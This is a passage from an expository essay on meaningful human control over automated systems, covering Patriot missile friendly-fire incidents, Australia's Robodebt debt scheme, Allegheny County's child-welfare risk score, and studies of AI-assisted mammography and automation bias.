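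The tracking condition requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare a system that meets this condition to a thermometer, whose mercury should move when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Likewise, a weapon should behave differently when there is a moral reason to hold fire, and should ignore differences that don't matter morally.

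Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must have a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a machine that acts alone could meet both. A machine could also fail both even if it waits for someone to press a button before it acts.

The Patriot failed the tracking condition in the case of the Tornado. The most important reason not to fire was that the crew were allies, but the computer couldn't detect that directly. It relied on the flight path and the lack of a radio reply, which could mean a broken transponder as easily as an enemy. The people in the system could have corrected it, but they had too little information. The failure is easier to see with the F/A-18. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to give themselves a chance to reconsider,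 and the tactical director wanted only to get ready, but the system responded to neither reason.

Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge. The crew that shot down the Tornado knew the procedures but not the system's weakness, and the tactical director did not have the automatic mode in mind when he gave his order. Other people did understand the danger. Testers had seen the misclassifications, and Hawley had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode. A technical specialist on the later investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Read literally, the tracing condition requires only one person with this understanding among those who design or use the system. But Hawley was a psychologist in another office who could not get anyone to listen, and it would be odd to conclude that his understanding put the Patriot under meaningful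 human control.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address part of this problem by proposing four properties for designers to aim at. The system should have a defined range of situations in which its use is morally acceptable, the human and the machine should have compatible representations of what is happening, and the machine's actions should be explicitly linked to people who know they are responsible. A person's responsibility should also match their ability and authority to control the system. If the Army had applied this last property, it could not have expected the crew to catch errors that it had not trained or equipped them to see.

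### Measuring control in drivers

Tracking and tracing are hard to observe, and few studies have tried to measure them while a person is using a machine. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tried to do so with 24 people in a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane road and overtook slower traffic. In half of the automated drives the driver and the system steered together, and in the other half they traded control. In every automated drive, the system silently failed and steered towards a motorcyclist, so the driver had to step in.

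After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that, for example, they had enough control, the car understood their intentions and they felt responsible. The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and what the drivers did, such as how quickly they reacted. They confirmed one: the more the driver and the system pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. With 15 tests, one could easily come out positive by chance, but this result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

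Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure also felt more in control. George and colleagues suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. If so, asking people whether they are in control could give a misleading picture of their safety.

The car only followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, so drivers felt understood when its steering happened to agree with theirs. The study therefore measured the experience of control, whereas the tracking condition concerns whether a system really responds to human reasons. The Patriot crew may well have felt in control when they fired. George and colleagues call their results preliminary, and the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and recruited around one Dutch university. Still, the study shows that steering data and drivers' own reports can't yet substitute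 for each other.

### A number for the person's share

Douer and Meyer took a mathematical route. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much a person contributes to what a joint system does, over and above the machine. It concerns causal responsibility and leaves blame to others. For a weapon that labels objects and a person who decides whether to fire, the share is

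Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome (fire or hold), *Y* is the machine's label, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. The bottom of the fraction measures how uncertain the outcome is to someone who knows only how often the system fires. The top measures how uncertain it remains once they also know the machine's label. Any remaining uncertainty must come from the person.

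In an invented example, the machine examines 100 objects and labels 20 as targets. The operator fires at 18 of these and at 2 of the other 80.

- The system fires in 20 cases out of 100, so *H*(*Z*) is 0.72 bits.
- Among objects labelled as targets, the operator fires 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Among the rest it is 2.5%, which leaves 0.17 bits.
- Weighted by the number of objects, *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.23 bits.
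- The operator's share is 0.23 / 0.72, or about 32%.

An operator who always followed the label would score 0, and one who ignored it would score 100%.

Douer and Meyer then calculated what a rational operator would do, given how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20%, and at three times as good it is close to zero. A rational operator defers to a machine that much better, even when the operator has the final say. In this model, the share is the same whether the operator must authorise a shot or can only stop it. That result depends on ignoring time, so it does not cover an operator who is too distracted to respond in time.

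In the model, the operator has separate information about the target and knows how reliable the machine is. The Patriot crew had little of either, so their share of responsibility would probably have been very low. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading, because it gives people a duty without much influence and can expose them to unjustified blame.

ResQu gives odd results when read as a measure of control. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would score 100%, because the toss doesn't depend on the machine's output. An operator who studied every case carefully and always agreed with a machine that was always right would score 0, even though she would have stopped the machine if it had been wrong. The power to stop a mistake is a large part of what people mean by control, but ResQu includes it only when the operator uses it.

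It is also an average over many cases and can't assess a single event. For single events, Douer and Meyer describe another measure, 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of other things that would have to change before a person's choice made the difference. If the Patriot crew had refused to fire, the Tornado would probably have landed safely. Nothing else had to change, so *N* is 0 and the crew scores 1, the maximum. Their decision was decisive that night, yet a crew in their position would almost always have followed the machine's suggestion. Blame tends to follow from the crew's decisive role, but their likelihood of following the machine matters more for preventing the next accident.

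### Does delegation wear away moral skill?

People who only ratify what a machine proposes may also get worse at judging for themselves. Shannon Vallor makes this argument about moral judgement in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire moral wisdom through practice. Soldiers learn restraint by facing situations that call for it, acting, and living with the result. If weapons take over decisions about the use of force, soldiers get fewer chances to practise, and those who join later may never acquire the skill.

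The closest evidence from the Patriot concerns a technical skill. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which found that some of the skills officers needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". The stated reason was 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles. This supports the general point that skills fade without practice, but automation was at most part of the cause, and tracking aircraft is not a moral skill. Vallor's argument rests mainly on analogy with other skills. Testing it would require long studies of soldiers' judgement, with and without autonomous weapons.

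Machines might instead free people to exercise judgement where it matters, and Vallor herself allows that technology could improve moral skill. Similarly, Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that tired or overloaded people run short of, so it matters where they use it. They also think that people notice things no targeting system can. A system may correctly identify an enemy soldier whom it is lawful to attack but miss a reason to spare him. Wood and Rebera are confident that machines will never manage this, but they base that on a philosophical claim about judgement, not on tests of current systems.

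Automation can free operators' attention, but this improves their judgement only if the organisation plans for it. The Patriot took over much of the tracking and classifying, and the Army could have used the time saved to teach crews to question the system. Instead, it gave them training that investigators criticised for consisting of "rote drills". The Army later added exercises that resemble the 2003 accidents and taught crews how to query a classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short for such a complex job. It is also hard to reflect on moral questions in a minute while apparently under attack. Devitt notes that soldiers can practise quick responses but can't hurry careful deliberation, so she wants commanders to deliberate beforehand.

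### The case for speed and the talks at the UN

The strongest military reason for automation is that some attacks leave no time for human control. Hawley, who doubts that people can reliably supervise such systems, accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. In 2003, Patriot interceptors engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and the missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

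After the second accident, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected pilots, but in effect it took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission to fire. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriot needed to stop. Requiring a distant officer to approve every shot can therefore also lead to deaths.

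Devitt adds that autonomous systems give a force greater numbers and suit both very slow and very fast work. An uncrewed submarine may travel for weeks through empty ocean, where a human monitor would soon lose concentration. Douer and Meyer expect future weapons to surpass people at telling combatants from civilians. If they do, and humans were still required to make the decisions, some civilians would die whom a machine would have spared. This is a forecast, though, and a weapon that performs well in one war may not do so in the next. The Patriot's automatic mode, for example, came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and Hawley's early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft in a crowded sky.

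Militaries can keep much of this benefit without giving a machine the same freedom everywhere. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry thought the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. These measures limit the mistakes a machine can make, and most don't depend on anyone being alert in the final minute.

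Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and reports that the phrase was central to the talks by 2014. It finds broad support for the idea but no agreed definition. The United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and vague, and its own policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and effective human supervision of the rest, with the ability to switch them off in time.

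A treaty's effect would depend on which definition it adopted. A treaty that required a person to approve each shot would have forbidden what happened to the F/A-18 but permitted what happened to the Tornado. One based on tracking and tracing would cover both cases, but inspectors would have to examine a weapon's criteria, its crews' training and its chain of command, which few armed forces would willingly allow.

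In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it should be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Its mandate runs until the treaty's review conference, due in November 2026, where governments will have to decide what to do next.

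## Welfare offices: removing the official's discretion and keeping it

A Patriot crew had about a minute to question the computer's classification, but a welfare office usually has days and can often reverse a wrong decision, so checking a machine ought to be easier there. Whether anyone checks depends partly on officials' discretion, meaning how far they may decide a case on their own judgement. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of this discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare workers a computer's risk score and left most decisions to them.

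In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy, because they decide how general rules apply to particular people. They rarely have the time or money to do the job as the rules describe it, so they ration their effort and sort people into rough types. Discretion allows an official to notice that a rule doesn't fit a case, but it also leaves more room for the official's prejudices and shortcuts.

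Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers changed such work in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). In a "screen-level" bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but a computer structures what they do. In a "system-level" bureaucracy, the computer decides routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. Discretion then passes to the people who turn the law into software. Robodebt was close to system-level, and Allegheny's hotline is closer to screen-level.

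### How a year's pay became a debt

In Australia, a person's entitlement to income support depends on what they earn each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of records by computer. Services Australia, as the department is now called, says the scheme ran from a pilot in early 2015 until late 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported on it in July 2023, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of its overview.

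When the records differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. If the fortnightly average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

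Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, truthfully reports this and receives $500 a fortnight in benefit. In this simplified example, recipients can earn $150 a fortnight before their benefit is reduced, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that.

- Her pay for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights.
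- The system therefore treats her as earning $1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, which is $850 above the limit.
- It cuts her entitlement by half of that, $425, which leaves $75 of the $500 she received.
- Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment is 13 × $425 = $5,525, and a 10% penalty brings the debt to $6,077.50.

She owes nothing. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the overpayment would have been real, but her yearly total would still have been $26,000, so no calculation based only on that total could distinguish the two cases. She would also get the false debt if she logged on and confirmed the $26,000, because the department did not warn people that it would average the figure they confirmed.

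Many people claim benefits because they have lost work, so irregular earnings are common among claimants. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

### Who had to prove the debt

The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt's first target was 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, or about 14 times as many for each year as officers had reviewed. The government expected the package containing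 the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, and most of those savings depended on removing officers from the process.

Under the new arrangement, the recipient had to disprove the debt. This resembles level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts unless a person objects in time. But the person who could object was a member of the public who had no training and often did not know how the system worked.

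Many people could not object effectively. The department asked for evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. Designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017 averaging had decided 76% of them, with debts against 99,404 people.

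The officers who remained had little power to correct mistakes. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a complaint from a long-serving worker at Centrelink, the government's welfare service. She told a journalist that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. The minister's office dismissed her claims, though the department was introducing a manual check for some of the problems. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The system never achieved the promised savings, partly because of this extra staffing and partly because it had overestimated how much people owed.

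Robodebt still involved a lot of discretion, as Bovens and Zouridis would expect. Somebody chose to treat a yearly income total as proof of fortnightly income, and the software applied that choice to hundreds of thousands of cases. An officer who made the same mistake by hand could only have affected their own cases, and a colleague might have questioned it.

Appeals did not correct the rule either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, set aside some debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but kept averaging for everyone else. Because the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, other recipients could not easily learn of them.

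Automation was only part of the problem. If the department had held accurate fortnightly pay records, the same computer could have found real overpayments quickly without accusing the woman in the example. It could also have found underpayments, if the government had wanted to look for them.

### Who answered for Robodebt

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Shortly afterwards, as part of a settlement, the Federal Court declared that such averages could not establish a debt. The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. The commission knew of people who died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports at least three known deaths. The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and wrote that it made many people feel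 like criminals.

Anyone who understood Robodebt's arithmetic could predict its errors, unlike the behaviour of the machines that worried Matthias. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the scheme needed new legislation. The proposal Cabinet approved the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, examined the scheme in 2017. Officials misled his office about the 2014 advice, and he reported that the system produced accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

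The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it said that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that repeated inquiries would be oppressive. It began investigating in April 2025, and its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concluded that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers at the Department of Social Services while they prepared the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the scheme's development, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services.

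The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Its findings required only proof on the balance of probabilities, and a criminal court could not have heard some of the most important admissions. The inquiries identified individuals who had done wrong, but their findings concerned deception in two episodes. Many others designed, ran or defended the scheme without such deception, and it is harder to say what each of them deserves.

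Elish's moral crumple zone usually protects a technology at the expense of its operator. Here it protected the system for four years at the expense of the recipients, who had no control over it. They were accused and penalised, and some were visited by debt collectors, while ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it.

In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, on top of an earlier $112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, people should receive the money before the end of 2026.

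Reform of automated decisions has gone more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that departments explain in plain language when and how they automate decisions, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules. It also recommended that the government consider having a body audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted all the numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but has not yet published a draft of the legal framework. An independent member of parliament introduced her own bill in September 2026.

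Another Australian agency has restricted officials in a similar way. The Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, has criticised a tool that determines how much home care older people receive. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that the tool often underestimates their needs and that the assessors who visit them are not allowed to correct its result.

### The risk score in Allegheny County

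At Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. If they miss a dangerous home, a child may be hurt, but an unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and damage its trust in public services. Workers have the caller's account and hundreds of items of data on the family, including past welfare cases and criminal records, which is more than they can easily go through for every call.

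In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these data into a score from 1 to 20. One statistical model estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The screen shows the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the label "mandatory screen-in" appears. Despite the label, a worker can still close the case without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

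The county later discovered that a fault had caused the tool to read certain data as zero, making some scores too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the mistake to test whether workers followed wrong scores. Deliberately giving workers false scores about real children would have been unethical. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score shown to workers. They studied decisions made from January 2015 to December 2017 on 11,802 calls, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

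The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, probably because the county could not afford more, but they shifted towards cases with high scores. Among cases whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

But workers' decisions matched the corrected scores more closely than the faulty ones they had seen. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have noticed signs of danger that the faulty score left out.

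They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated cases with inflated scores about as often as cases with correct ones. When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, they still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with the label. The lower rate shows some resistance, especially as closing such a case required a supervisor's approval.

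Later outcomes suggest that many of the overrides were sound. In the 11 to 15 group, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but to only 15% of the rest. The share of all investigations that led to a new case rose from 18% before the tool to 21% after it. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the homes that call workers chose not to investigate. The investigators also belonged to the same system as the call workers and may have shared their assumptions.

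The result also does not show that people can catch a machine's mistakes in general. Workers could open the records that the tool had misread, so they might see three earlier reports where the tool had counted none. They would have had no such clue if the data had been correct but the model had given them the wrong weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that all the workers in the study had learned to screen calls without a score. They leave open whether people who join after the tool's introduction will be as good at noticing when it is wrong.

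### Race and the workers' judgement

A tool that learns from public records may treat poor and Black families as riskier partly because public agencies have recorded more about them. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after one such tool came into use, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. They concluded that the tool had not significantly changed the disparity.

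*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compares four years of the county's screening decisions with the decisions the score alone would have produced. The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children was 9% with workers deciding, and would have been 20% under the algorithm alone. In interviews about how they used the score, workers described looking at the family's situation as a whole and allowing for things the algorithm could not take into account.

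The two studies are compatible because a tool can leave the existing disparity roughly unchanged when people use it with judgement, but make it much larger if the county let it decide alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the call screeners have to correct for the bias of a tool that has made their decisions more complicated.

A smaller gap does not by itself prove that decisions were better. Workers could narrow it by leaving alone Black families who did not need investigating, or by missing some Black children who were in danger. The algorithm-only figure is also hypothetical, since the county never ran the hotline on the algorithm alone, and a county that did might set a different threshold.

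In other circumstances, the score may correct the person. In the field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), giving child-protection workers access to an algorithm reduced the excess of investigations of Black children among those with low risk scores. Workers without a score may have relied partly on stereotypes, while a low score may have led them to compare the child with other low-risk children instead. The workers said they wanted to treat families more equally, so the effect might not appear among less willing staff.

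### When overrides make decisions worse

Much of the research on American courts identifies officials' judgement as the problem. Many judges now see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Reformers expected these scores to reduce jailing sharply, but the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review found a small reduction or none, largely because judges differed widely in how often they followed the recommendations. A defendant's freedom could therefore depend heavily on the judge.

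In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in jailing grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations based on the scores more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. For example, if a tool rated 100 Black and 100 white defendants as low risk and recommended releasing them all, but judges jailed 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white defendants, the overrides alone would create a gap.

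Judges may also correct some kinds of error more readily than others. When clerical mistakes in Maryland produced the wrong recommended sentence, judges tended to accept recommendations for violent offenders that were too low and discount those that were too high. The Allegheny workers did roughly the reverse, as they were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

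Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a tool after seeing it make mistakes. It is the opposite of automation bias. In some experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result, and in another they overrode highly reliable predictions. For decades, statistical models have outperformed experts at many forecasting tasks, and people who see a model's forecast often still do worse than the model. These findings are the best argument for giving officials less discretion. If an official has no information that the model lacks, most departures from the model will add error, and they may reflect prejudice the official is unaware of.

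Consistency also makes mistakes easier to correct. Robodebt made the same mistake everywhere, so the government could identify the debts that relied on averaging and refund them together once it admitted the mistake. Decisions affected by a caseworker's prejudice can't be listed in this way. But consistency is only useful if the rule is right or someone has the power to change it, and in Australia the people who first saw the mistake didn't have that power.

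The evidence from Kentucky and Allegheny supports different amounts of discretion for different kinds of error. A call worker who hears a frightened child knows something the score cannot include, and should be free to act on it. A judge who feels uneasy about a defendant may have no comparable fact. An agency could ask officials to record their reason for each override, then compare outcomes to see whose overrides help and whose do harm. It would still learn less about families it did not investigate and defendants it did not release, so some bad overrides would remain hidden.

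## Reading mammograms with AI: when a second opinion helps and when it misleads

A cancer that radiologists miss in breast screening may show up before the woman's next appointment. Researchers can count these cancers to estimate how well radiologists read mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, with and without artificial intelligence. Child-welfare agencies usually lack even this partial check, because they rarely learn what investigators would have found in a home they never visited.

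### From two readers to one

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each woman's mammograms. They can take a difficult case to a consensus meeting, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in Germany interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

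A Swedish trial called MASAI tested a different division of the work. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave almost every examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it.

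| Risk score | Radiologists | Help from the program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | Score only |
| 8 to 9 | One | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 9.8 or more | Two | As above, plus an "extra-high risk" flag |

The program alone determined how many people would read each examination, but radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They could see the program's score from the start, but its marks stayed hidden until they turned them on, which the instructions said to do at the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected a low score to prevent needless recalls and a high one to make missed cancers less likely.

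### More cancers for less work

The two groups were almost equal in size, so their totals are easy to compare.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists working with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer.

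The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI was "non-inferior" to double reading, which required ruling out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met this requirement, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

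These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5% in both groups.

In the MASAI trial, radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and detections of the least aggressive kind of early cancer did not increase, which suggests that many were worth finding. But as Sánchez (2026) points out in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the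 trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman with the extra-high flag unless it was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. If they had recalled everyone with a score of 10, the recall rate would have been at least 7.2% instead of 2.1%. Much of the benefit therefore depended on radiologists being willing and able to reject the program's warnings.

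### What the trial cannot show about skill

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, which made the comparison fairer because neither group had better radiologists. Before each session they rolled a die, and they read without AI if they rolled 1 to 3. Since all of them used AI in some sessions, the trial had no comparison group of radiologists who never used it, so it can't show whether using the program changed anyone's skill. If it made the 16 worse at reading unaided, they would have found fewer cancers in the standard group, and AI would have looked better than it was.

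The gap in cancer detection between the two groups may have widened during the trial, though the evidence is weak. Sánchez reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The final totals imply rates of about 7 and 4.5 among the remaining 26,000 or so women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with AI and perhaps trusting it more. The drop in the group without AI is consistent with a loss of skill, but it amounts to fewer than ten cancers and could easily be chance.

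Researchers in Poland have tried to measure such a loss directly in colonoscopy. MASAI provides even less evidence about never-skilling, because all but two of its radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms and had learned the work before they had the program.

### Deliberately wrong suggestions

Interval cancers show that a reading failed, but not whether the program misled the radiologist. To study how people respond to bad advice, researchers have to know which advice is bad, and the simplest way is to make up the advice themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers gave them a suggestion for each mammogram and told them it came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions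 were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

The table shows the average share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The details of each group's experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
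|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearly 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups did about equally well. With wrong ones, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The beginners rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2, so following it may have seemed sensible to them.

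Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the study can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong anyway, or how much the correct suggestions helped.

The effect may be smaller in a clinic than in the experiment. The system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez says is far more often than systems in clinical use are wrong, and no patient depended on the answers. The system also suggested a finished category, whereas a MASAI radiologist could look at the image first and then judge whether a marked spot looked like cancer.

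But the experiment may also understate the effect. A radiologist who sees several odd suggestions in one sitting has more reason to be suspicious than one whose program has been right for months. Research that the NTSB cited after the Tempe crash found that people miss more failures when a system rarely fails. Dratsch also suspects that repetitive screening work encourages automation bias, as he said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the experiment's fifty mammograms are few compared with a normal week's work.

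### Students in a simulated cockpit

Experiments of this kind began in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had the computer's help, and the experimenter told them that the computer could be wrong but the gauges and map never were. Of the 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

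Students who had the computer's help missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Skitka calls this an error of omission. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

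Excessive trust does not explain these results well, because the students relied on the computer even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations, including that people avoid mental effort, treat computers as authorities, and work less hard when they share a task. If sharing is the cause, two radiologists might also work a little less hard when each knows the other will read the images. The deference is not specific to machines either, since in an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert.

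Professional pilots in a flight simulator also made errors of commission. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they had been reminded of five other signs of fire they could check. Afterwards, they said that a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The abstract of the 1999 article emphasises that students without the computer were better at monitoring. But according to the NASA report, students with the computer gave more correct responses over all 100 events, 88.7 compared with 83.7. Their gains on the 88 events where the computer worked were larger than their losses on the 12 where it failed.

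### A cancer with no mark on it

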